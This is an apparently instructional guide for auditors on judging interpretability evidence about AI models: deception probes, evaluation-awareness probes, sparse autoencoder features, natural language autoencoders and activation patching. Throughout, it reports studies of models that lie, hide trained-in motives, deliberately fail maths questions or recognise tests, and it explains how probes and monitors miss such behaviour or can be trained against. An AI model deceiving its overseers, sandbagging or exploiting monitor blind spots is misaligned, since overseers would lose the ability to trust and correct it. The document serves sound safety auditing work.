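In general, if *d* is the share of transcripts that are deceptive, *t* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct}=\frac{t\,d}{t\,d+f(1-d)}$$

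Readers easily mistake the probe's 90% sensitivity for the chance that a flagged transcript is deceptive, an error that doctors also make with medical tests. When deception is rare, the false positive rate matters much more than a few percentage points of sensitivity. If 0.1% of transcripts are deceptive, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct.

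The probe can still be useful. In the 1% case, reviewers would find 900 of the 1,000 deceptive transcripts by reading 2,880 instead of 100,000. But reporting the flags themselves as a finding would be a mistake, because "the probe flagged 2.9% of transcripts as deceptive" makes deception sound nearly three times as common as it is.

A lab that knows both error rates can correct for this by subtracting the false positive rate from the flag rate, then dividing by the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate. Here that gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%, the right answer. But if the false positive rate were really 2.5%, the same flags would imply that only about 0.4% of transcripts were deceptive. An auditor should therefore ask what material the lab used to measure its false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues set their thresholds on replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary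 instructions, and honest replies in a tense negotiation or a long coding session might well score higher.

### What zero flags can rule out

Now suppose that the lab runs a probe on 3,000 independent transcripts and gets no flags. If the true flag rate were *r*, the probability of this would be (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

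$$(1-r)^{3000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad r\approx 0.001$$

The result therefore rules out a flag rate above about 0.1%. A handy approximation for any number of transcripts *n* is 3/*n*.

This is a limit on the flag rate, but an auditor wants one on the rate of deception. If the probe catches a share *t* of deceptive transcripts (its sensitivity), the flag rate is at least *t* times the rate of deception, so the rate of deception can be at most about 0.1% divided by *t*. With a sensitivity of 90%, the limit is 0.11%. With 10% it is 1%, and with 1% it is 10%, so a model that deceived someone in nearly one transcript in ten could also produce zero flags. If nobody knows the probe's sensitivity to the kind of deception at issue, zero flags set no limit on how often it occurs.

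The sensitivity must also be measured at the threshold the lab used. A probe with a false positive rate of 2% should raise about 60 false flags in 3,000 honest transcripts. If a lab reports none, it must have used a much stricter threshold or tested on material where the probe behaves differently, so its published sensitivity of 90% may not apply.

The transcripts have to be independent as well. If the lab made its 3,000 transcripts by running 100 scenarios 30 times each, and the model behaves much the same way in every run of a scenario, the effective sample size is closer to 100. The limit on the flag rate then rises to about 3%.

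### Probes that respond to format or wording

This arithmetic assumes that the probe responds to deception, or to whatever else it is named for. A probe will use any difference between its two sets of training examples, and those sets often differ in several ways.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe in the standard way to distinguish exam-style benchmark questions from real user messages of matching length. The probe, trained on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights, separated the two almost perfectly. Devbunova then had another model rewrite the user messages as benchmark questions, for instance by adding four answer options, and the probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluations. Rewriting the user messages in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout.

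Some of these may not have been errors. A person given a multiple-choice question might also suspect a test, and it would be reasonable for a model to do the same. But the probe also missed every conversational prompt from the test data, which suggests that it relied on layout alone.

To address this, Devbunova trained a second probe on evaluations and ordinary messages, each in both formats. It misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages. This is encouraging, but the probe had seen all four kinds of example in training, so it may partly have learned to recognise their sources. Neither probe classified any of the harmful requests in HarmBench, or in a similar collection called AdvBench, as an evaluation. Tests of this kind matter most for safety, and the result doesn't show whether the probes failed or the model did not recognise the tests.

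Larger models may rely less on formatting to recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) distinguishes three reasons models give for suspecting a test: its formatting, their memory of a known benchmark, and inference about the prompt's purpose. A probe that depends on formatting could become less informative as models come to infer the prompt's purpose instead.

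The same problem can make a perfect score worthless. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell three types of logical reasoning apart, and it was right 100% of the time. When they removed information about format and source from the activations, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, roughly the level of guessing. But each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing information about the source also removed information about the type. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the model represents the three types separately. A deception probe would have the same problem if its lies all came from one dataset and its honest replies all came from another.

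The wording of the prompts used to build a probe can affect its results even when the tasks stay the same. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways to tell a model that it was being evaluated and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and combined them to build 36 probes for each model from identical tasks. Noël then tested whether larger models scored higher for test awareness. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.82 to +0.94 when only the wording for ordinary use changed. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether test awareness rises with size, and both of their results lie within this range.

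Only 0.8% of the variation in the scores came from consistent differences between the models. Most of the rest came from how each model reacted to each wording. Even unlimited test questions with a single wording would raise the reliability of the comparison only from 0.018 to 0.021, where 1 is perfectly reliable, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. The models are small and the 36 wordings are Noël's own, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But if a lab reports that its new model has a lower test-awareness score than the last one, an auditor should give the difference little weight until the lab has repeated the comparison with several wordings.

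### Random labels as a control

A probe can also do well by memorising. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a check for this called a control task. They assigned each word a random label that it kept wherever it appeared, and trained a probe to predict these labels from a language model's activations. The model could not have learned the labels, because they were random. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) note in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* that probes can still reach high accuracy on such tasks, because the activations identify the words and the probe can learn a label for each.

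Hewitt and Liang proposed reporting the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the random one, which they called selectivity. If a probe is right 95% of the time about grammar and 90% of the time about random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 95% is weak evidence that the model represents grammar. Researchers use random labels to test how much the probe can learn by itself and a randomised network to test how much the model's training contributes.

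Control tasks need to be adapted for the probes that labs now use. Noël points out that many test-awareness probes are simple differences between averages, built on one dataset and scored on another, so they have little opportunity to memorise. The choice of direction needs a control instead, so Noël also scored directions that contained no information about evaluation. These still reproduced a substantial part of each published score, because the test set compared synthetic multiple-choice questions with real user requests, which were easy to tell apart by surface form.

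### New kinds of lie

A probe that passes these checks may still recognise only the kind of lie it was trained on. Researchers can test for this with Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025), a collection of lies and honest replies from models with public weights. The lies differ in the model's reason for lying and in what it lies about. In one setting, a system prompt instructs the model to deceive. In another, a user with a harmful purpose asks whether the model knows how to do something dangerous, and the model falsely says it does not.

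Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on the instructed lies, as part of a larger study of how much access, data and computing power auditors need. The detectors were small neural networks, which are more flexible than linear probes. With full access and the most data, the detectors had an average AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie and 0.67 on other kinds. More training data often slightly worsened results on other kinds, plausibly because the detectors became more specialised.

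Probes can perform worse than chance. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained five kinds of probe on other lies and tested them on a Mistral model's false denials of dangerous knowledge. The AUROC was between 0.12 and 0.19, which means that if you pair an honest reply with a lie at random, the probes scored the honest reply as more deceptive more than four times out of five. A probe trained on examples from this setting reached about 0.95, so the activations did contain the relevant information, though this probe had the advantage of reading them after a follow-up question about deception. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents such denials in the opposite way to plain fabrications. A simpler possibility is that the probes partly respond to caution, since a false denial resembles a polite refusal, while an honest reply admits to knowing something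 dangerous.

At the default threshold, these five probes caught at most 1% of the false denials. A lab that used one of them to search for such lies could find almost none, even in a model that lied every time. Reversing the scores would fix detection of false denials but spoil detection of lies about whether the model was a human or an AI, on which the standard linear probe had an AUROC of up to 0.84.

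Cooney and colleagues compared lies that a prompt requests with lies that come from training. They made 13 versions of two Qwen models, each of which hid something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of deliberately failing maths questions. The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) was 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on trained lies, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, because the probe still ranked lies above honest replies more often than not, but the threshold set using ordinary replies no longer separated them.

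The Apollo probe again did no better than guessing when the researchers used a prompt to make an unmodified Qwen model hide the user's gender, so training was not the only cause of the probe's failures. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on these prompted secrets but much worse on secrets that models had been trained to keep, so for that probe training does seem to explain the difference.

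Part of the poor performance on benchmarks may come from bad labels. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, which is hard to establish. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answers in a Liars' Bench setting where models pick wrong answers to multiple-choice questions under harmful pressure. For Llama 3.3 70B, the check contradicted 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. Random label errors pull the AUROC towards 0.5, so they could help explain why the detectors of Goyal and colleagues did no better than guessing in that setting, but they cannot explain an AUROC as far below 0.5 as 0.12.

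In an encouraging result for probes, Cooney and colleagues found that, across 31 models with public weights, lie detectors worked better on the more capable ones, at least for prompted lies. They think detectors could plausibly contribute to a wider audit, but that current ones cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

A probe can also stop working if developers train the model against it, because this may lower the probe's score without changing the behaviour the probe is meant to detect.

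### Information the model carries but does not use

Even a probe that detects the right thing may not show why a model acts as it does. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 while the model, Gemma 2 9B, was instructed to answer deceptively. They used an SAE to break the activations into features, then ranked the features twice, once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how strongly small changes to it affected the model's choice between "true" and "false". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

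They then removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Much of what the probe measured therefore had little influence on the answer.

Removing the probe's whole direction still changed 18.1% of answers, so the probe is relevant to behaviour and the gap concerns the individual features. The experiment covers only one layer of one model. Removing influential features did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. If a lab reports that removing a "deception direction" changed a model's behaviour, an auditor should ask whether the model became more truthful.

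Claims about individual neurons, the units that make up a layer, need similar care. Cavus and colleagues re-examined a method that uses a probe to pick out a few "hallucination neurons", which supposedly drive a model's false answers. The probes performed well, with an AUROC of up to 0.974. But 19 of the 22 selected neurons were closely correlated with unselected ones, and repeating the selection on resampled data often gave a different set. On one set of trivia questions, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The selected neurons seem to have some effect, but others might have worked equally well.

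### Questions to ask a lab about a probe

Each of these questions targets one of the faults above.

- **What share of known lies does the probe catch at the threshold you use?** A high AUROC can hide a low sensitivity. The lab should give both error rates for the same unit, such as a whole transcript.
- **How many flags did people check, and how many were correct?** When deception is rare, most flags may be false even if the probe is good.
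- **How many independent situations lie behind a result of zero flags?** Repeated runs of a few scenarios make the limit look tighter than it is.
- **What happens when you change the format or wording and keep the meaning?** The lab should show ordinary material in the style of a test, and results for several wordings.
- **How well does the same method predict random labels?** If it does nearly as well, the probe may be memorising. For a probe built from averages, the lab should report the scores of unrelated directions instead.
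- **Which kinds of lie did you leave out of training, and what was the worst result on them?** An average can hide a setting where the probe ranks lies and honest replies the wrong way round.
- **How do you know that the model believed otherwise when it made the false statements?** Without evidence of this, the labels may be wrong, and so may the sensitivity.
- **What changes when you remove the direction, compared with a random one?** The lab needs to answer this if it claims that the probe explains behaviour, but not if it only uses the probe as a monitor.
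- **Did you use the probe's scores to train the model or to choose between versions of it?** If so, the lab should measure the probe's sensitivity again on the final model.

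## Checking evidence from sparse features and written explanations

A lab that answers all of these questions well has still only searched for the properties it built probes for. Sparse features and NLA explanations can point to things that nobody thought to look for, but the features and explanations then need interpreting, and labs usually give that job to another language model.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

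An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}})$$

The SAE learns the numbers in *W* and *b* during training. ReLU replaces every negative result with zero, so most features end up with a strength of zero, which makes them inactive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active features. Each feature *j* has its own direction *d*, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to their strengths:

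$$\hat{x}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j\Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the SAE for using features. Raising λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. TopK SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping the *k* strongest features and setting the rest to zero.

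*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model whose activations contain 2,304 numbers each. The SAEs' dictionaries had 73,728 features, with about 160 active at a time in the main comparison. Researchers use such large dictionaries because a model may represent more concepts than its activations have numbers, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at once. If so, an SAE that rebuilds activations from a few directions might find the ones the model uses, though this isn't guaranteed because the loss rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity.

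Researchers usually report reconstruction accuracy as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. The best SAEs in this comparison reached about 0.85. Auditors should keep in mind the remaining 15% or so of the variance, because the SAE fails to reconstruct it and it could contain a rare but important signal.

### Where a label comes from

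After training, a feature is identified only by a number. Korznikov and colleagues used a standard method to label 200 randomly chosen features. For each feature, they collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly and had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, write a short description to serve as the label. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini then read the label and 100 passages, 50 that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 random ones that did not, and predicted which passages activated the feature. The label's score is the share of passages that this second copy classified correctly.

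Suppose the 15 passages that activate a feature most strongly all describe con artists, and a language model labels the feature "deception". That label is a hypothesis, and it could be wrong in two ways. The feature might also activate weakly on passages about magic tricks and surprise parties. Or it might be inactive when the model being studied lies in a code comment, because it responds to stories about deception rather than to deceiving.

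The score partly reflects the first error, since the test includes weaker activations. It hardly reflects the second, because random passages seldom involve deception, so the test rarely includes a deceptive passage on which the feature is inactive. A feature that responded to only a tenth of deceptive passages could still have a nearly perfect label score.

### Features that stay inactive when they should respond

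*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures how often a feature is active on texts similar to those that activate it. For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini received 15 activating passages, but no label for the feature, and wrote 10 more of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it.

Researchers sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million, and 2,061 met their conditions for testing. Of these, 1,347 had a label score of at least 0.9. Most of the 1,347 also had high sensitivity, meaning that they usually activated on new passages written to resemble their real examples. But 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations do not seem to explain the failures. Human judges, who did not know where each passage came from, rated 79% of the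 new passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

Only 6% of the well-labelled features were this unreliable, but the figure may understate the problem for safety work. To be included, a feature had to provide 15 examples within 2 million tokens and still respond to them after the researchers shortened them. A feature for deliberate deception might respond too rarely to be included. The new passages also imitated the feature's own examples, which may cover only part of what the label suggests. For example, a feature labelled "deception" could respond to every story about con artists but to no other kind of deception.

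Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity. One known cause is feature absorption. If an SAE has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, it can reduce its sparsity penalty by activating only the algebra feature on an algebra text. Similarly, a general "deception" feature could be inactive on the kinds of deception that have their own features.

Rewording a text can also switch a feature off. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested TopK SAEs on paraphrases using GPT-2, an old and small model. When they increased the dictionary size and the budget *k* together, the chance that a rare feature (one active between 0.5% and 5% of the time) stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 65% to 58.5%, while common features stayed above 95%. The averages exclude anything rarer. The budget was the main cause. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered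 the average for rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, because more of them only just made it into the top *k*, and a slight change in wording let others take their place. Reconstruction improved at the same time, so a lab that chose its SAE by reconstruction alone would have picked one with less reliable rare features.

### What a high label score proves

A single feature's label score also depends heavily on chance. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored about 250 features on each of two models. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Average scores were fairly stable, but individual features' scores were not. On a test much like the one above, lasting differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variation in scores across random draws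 on one model and 7% on the other. Under three of the four scoring methods, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

Many features are about equally good, which may be partly why their order is unstable, since even small errors would change it. Still, a lab that cites one feature's high score from a single sample of examples has given the auditor little evidence about that feature. The lab could easily repeat the test with new examples.

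Scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the label. In a method called fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The software had marked an average of 1.9 tokens in passages that activated the feature and 3.6 in those that did not. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number of marks in the inactive passages, had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. A similar rule without that information still scored 0.902 on new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

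Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and did not show that published rankings of features are wrong. The labels also contain information. On ordinary passages without these clues, predictions from the real labels had a correlation of 0.331 with the features' activity, compared with 0.013 for shuffled labels. Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best score of any rule that ignores the label. An auditor can ask for that comparison and for the result with shuffled labels.

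### SAEs with random parts and models with random weights

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether good scores show that an SAE has found the directions the model uses. They began with artificial activations, whose true directions they knew. Each activation combined about 20 directions from a set of 3,200, and some directions occurred much more often than others. Four SAE designs all reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. If SAEs behave the same way on real models, they will do worst on rare concepts, which would presumably include a hidden harmful goal.

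For the test on Gemma 2 2B, the researchers kept part of the SAE random. One version had fixed random decoder directions, another had a fixed random encoder, and in a third the decoder directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The scores were close to those of ordinary SAEs:

| Test | With random parts | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
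| Recognising a concept from one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These figures overstate how well the random versions performed, because no single version did this well on every test. The version with a fixed decoder scored 0.69 on recognising concepts but only about 0.55 on changing facts. The version with limited movement scored 0.73 on changing facts but 0.66 on recognising concepts. Both had a trained encoder, which determines when a feature is active and so has the most influence on its label. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. Training does seem to matter, but an auditor cannot infer from a good score that the SAE's directions are the model's own. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

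Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers in several ways, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. A larger language model then labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. Label scores then fell almost to chance.

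This is probably because random weights still pass on information about the words, which is also why a probe worked on the randomised BERT. An SAE can learn a feature for a single word, and the label "the word *test*" is then accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues did find that, in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of distinct tokens, while in the random models they remained tied to one or a few. An auditor can therefore check whether a "being tested" feature responds to situations that share no vocabulary.

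### Benchmarks and repeated training

A lab may defend its SAE with benchmark scores instead of evidence about individual features. The usual benchmark is SAEBench, a set of tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated the SAEBench tests with different random seeds, compared scores with the ground truth on artificial data, and tracked scores during training. At some settings, scores on two of the tests fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better. Chanin advises against using those two tests.

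The average label score was much steadier, varying by only about 0.004 between repeats. This is consistent with van der Ben and colleagues' findings, since an average over many features can be stable while the individual scores are not. But when Chanin compared SAEs that differed in only one design choice, just 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. A small advantage on SAEBench is therefore a poor reason to prefer one SAE over another, and it does not show that the feature cited in a safety case is sound.

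A feature that belongs to the model, rather than to one SAE training run, should reappear when researchers train another SAE. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as the same feature only if both the encoder and decoder directions were closely aligned. For one SAE design, the share of features that matched rose from 2.2% at 5 million activations to 28.9% at 50 million. For another, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. Reconstruction at 50 million was already close to that at 500 million.

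More than half of the features therefore had no close counterpart, although the SAEs rebuilt activations about equally well. This experiment varies the amount of data, so it does not show how much two full-sized runs would differ. Earlier work that Ghosh and colleagues cite found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn substantially different features. However, another study they cite found that the features that fail to recur contribute little to reconstruction, and that as groups they cover regions of activation space that do recur. Two SAEs might thus capture the same information but divide it up differently. If only one of them has a "deception" feature, the lab should not describe that feature as a part of the model.

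### Using features to find hypotheses

These problems matter less if a lab uses features only to decide what to examine next. A false lead then wastes some time, but a later experiment can expose it. The uses of SAEs that Tian and colleagues mention include exploring training data and finding unexpected information in activations. Anthropic used features this way to select training transcripts of Mythos Preview for people to review.

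The quality of the leads depends on what the SAE has learned. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Anthropic had trained it to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. An SAE trained on general text pointed to individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but it did not reveal the motive behind them or reliably help the agents. In an earlier experiment, agents had succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the documents that described these biases to the model. An auditor of a real model may not know which documents the SAE's training data should include.

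A lab can also mislead itself when it chooses which features to report. Consider an invented case in which a lab compares 100,000 features on test prompts and real prompts, and no feature truly differs between the two. The lab runs a statistical test on each feature and keeps those with *p* below 0.001:

$$100{,}000\times 0.001=100$$

About 100 features pass by chance. Each looks impressive alone, because a difference that large would arise by chance only once in a thousand tests. If 3% of the labels in the dictionary concern testing, secrecy or deception, about three of the 100 features will have such a label, and those are the most likely to appear in a report.

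One remedy is a stricter threshold of 0.05 divided by 100,000, or 0.0000005, which keeps the chance of even one false result at 5% or less. Another is to retest the same 100 features on new prompts, where only about 0.1 features should pass the original threshold by chance. Either would remove most lucky results, but not features that respond to a real but irrelevant difference between the prompts, such as their length.

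### How researchers train an NLA

An NLA avoids the problem of choosing among thousands of labels, because it writes a new explanation for each activation. Of its two copies of the model, the verbalizer, which writes the explanation, receives a fixed prompt with the activation *h* in place of one token. The reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from that text, has only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. If *V* is the verbalizer and *R* the reconstructor, training reduces the average error

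$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

Untrained copies do this badly, and the verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and had it describe the information a language model would need to predict the next words. They trained the verbalizer to write such descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor to reconstruct activations from descriptions. This gave an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4. In the main stage, reinforcement learning trained the verbalizer to write explanations that helped the reconstructor recover the original activation, while the reconstructor trained on the same explanations. The finished NLAs reached an explained variance between 0.6 and 0.8.

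The loss does not reward explanations for being true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code in which ordinary words carry hidden information. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning. The examples from Claude Opus 4.5 may also introduce error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt for these "deliberately leads the witness", and that this introduces unknown biases.

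The best evidence for NLAs comes from cases where someone could check the explanation against something else. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the text gave any reason to think so. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. In another test, they edited explanations so that a reward became a penalty, then turned the difference into a steering direction. Steering with it changed the model's answers in the expected way more often than steering with a random direction did.

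### What Anthropic's 16% counts

To get figures such as Anthropic's 16% for unstated awareness in the destructive-coding test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, had the NLA explain the activation at each one, and used a language model to grade the explanations. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 explanations passed. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and their grades matched the language model's 97% of the time.

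The rule that one explanation is enough makes the figure sensitive to rare errors. If a share *q* of explanations wrongly passed, and the errors were independent, the share of transcripts counted as aware would be

$$1-(1-q)^{50}$$

With *q* at only 0.35%, this is 16%. A check of 186 explanations cannot rule out a 0.35% error rate. The low rate in ordinary conversations is better evidence, but for coding the closest comparison is a set of 50 real sessions inside Anthropic. Two of them counted as aware. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, which is reassuring, but with only 50 sessions the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

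The researchers also checked whether the measure changes as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away, but this test is partly circular because steering changes the activations that the NLA reads. More convincingly, when they rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in every case, though some differences were within the noise. But at least some rewrites also removed exam formatting, such as lettered answers, so the measure may be responding more to a prompt's format than to its purpose, as Devbunova found with probes.

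What counts as awareness is also debatable. One excerpt that passed was "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model might recognise the format of a well-known benchmark without concluding anything about how to behave.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unstated awareness, but recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A figure of 16% does not mean that the model believed it was in a test 16% of the time, and the true rate could be higher. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA measure showed less awareness than the model openly stated, apparently because the 50 tokens missed the short passage where the model stated it. Even the explanations for tokens next to that passage showed no awareness.

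### Where written explanations go wrong

NLAs often make false claims about the text in front of the model, and further training did not reduce the rate. For example, when the model was reading about Korean historical records, an explanation named a source that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Researchers established these patterns only for claims about the text, which they could check. Nobody knows whether repetition is an equally good sign of accuracy when an explanation describes a motive, because the same mistaken inference could occur at every token.

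The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may also infer more than the activation contains. It could guess from signs of a coding task with files at risk that the situation is a test, even if the model had not concluded this. A linear probe is much less able to make such inferences. But some information may be hard for a verbalizer to put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into the model.

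An NLA's findings also depend on which layer researchers apply it to. On the model with the hidden motive, explanations from an NLA trained just before the middle layer mentioned reward models, but those from one trained about two-thirds of the way through the model did not. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA found the motive in 12–15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with under 3% for agents with other tools. Despite this improvement, the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts to find a motive that Anthropic had planted. If such an investigation finds no hidden motive, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

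Compute also limits coverage. The NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it explains, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover a whole transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens. In a long coding session, a lab therefore has to choose which activations to explain, and the auditor should find out how it chose them.

### What to ask about features and explanations

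| Question for the lab | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| How many features did you search, and how did you choose the ones you report? | A large dictionary will contain convincing features by chance. Results on fresh prompts are the simplest check. |
| How often is this feature active on known examples of the concept? | Without this figure, an inactive feature is weak evidence that the concept is absent. |
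| What activates the feature weakly? | The label may describe only the strongest examples. |
| What is the label's score with new examples, and what do shuffled labels score? | A single score may reflect a lucky draw or clues in the test itself. |
| What does the same method find in a model with random weights? | A feature for a single word may reflect the text and nothing the model has learned. |
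| Does a second SAE, trained from a different random start, have the same feature? | If not, the feature may belong to the SAE and not to the model. |
| How many explanations did you read per transcript, and how many had to mention a test? | If one in 50 is enough, a tiny error rate can produce a large figure. |
| What is the rate in real use that closely resembles the test? | Ordinary conversations are too easy a comparison for a coding task. |
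| What evidence other than the NLA supports this explanation? | An explanation can be fluent and plausible but false. Training data, another tool or a change in behaviour could confirm it. |

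## Checking evidence from circuits, ablation and steering

An explanation of a model's behaviour is more credible if changing the part of the model it describes changes the behaviour as predicted. Without such a test, the evidence is only a correlation. Suppose a signal for "this is a test" is strong whenever a model doesn't delete the files. The signal might make the model cautious, or something else in the prompt might produce both the signal and the caution. Ablation can help distinguish these two explanations because it changes the signal without changing the prompt.

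However, an intervention can put the model into a state it would never reach by itself. The model may then behave differently for reasons unrelated to the signal.

### How activation patching works

Activation patching takes three runs, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls the clean, corrupt and patch runs. In the clean run, researchers give the model the original prompt and save its activations. In the corrupt run, they change the prompt to remove the information they are studying. In the patch run, they repeat the corrupt run but copy in one saved activation from the clean run, then let the model compute the rest as usual.

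They then need to measure how much of the original behaviour came back. Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives each possible next token a raw score called a logit. A common measure is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. The recovery score compares this measure across the three runs:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}$$

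In this invented example, a model has to answer "keep" or "delete" when asked what to do with a folder. The clean prompt describes the folder as a test copy, and the corrupted prompt describes it as a live copy. The logit for "keep" minus the logit for "delete" is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 in the patched run:

$$\frac{2.0-(-1.0)}{3.0-(-1.0)}=\frac{3.0}{4.0}=0.75$$

The copied activation therefore restored three quarters of the lost preference for keeping the files. This does not mean it is responsible for three quarters of the behaviour. Several activations could each score 0.75, because the scores do not have to add up to 1.

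Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. This tests whether the behaviour depends on a part, while copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the part is enough to restore the behaviour. If either of two pathways can produce the behaviour alone, restoring one may score highly, while disrupting only one may have almost no effect. An auditor should therefore ask for both results.

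### How the set-up changes the result

The recovery score depends on the measure, so a lab could report different scores for the same experiment. If "keep" and "delete" are the only possible answers, the logits in the example correspond to a 95% probability of "keep" in the clean run, 27% in the corrupted run and 88% in the patched run. Recovery is about 0.90 when measured in probabilities, instead of 0.75. If researchers only look at which answer is more likely, recovery is complete, because the patch changes that answer from "delete" back to "keep".

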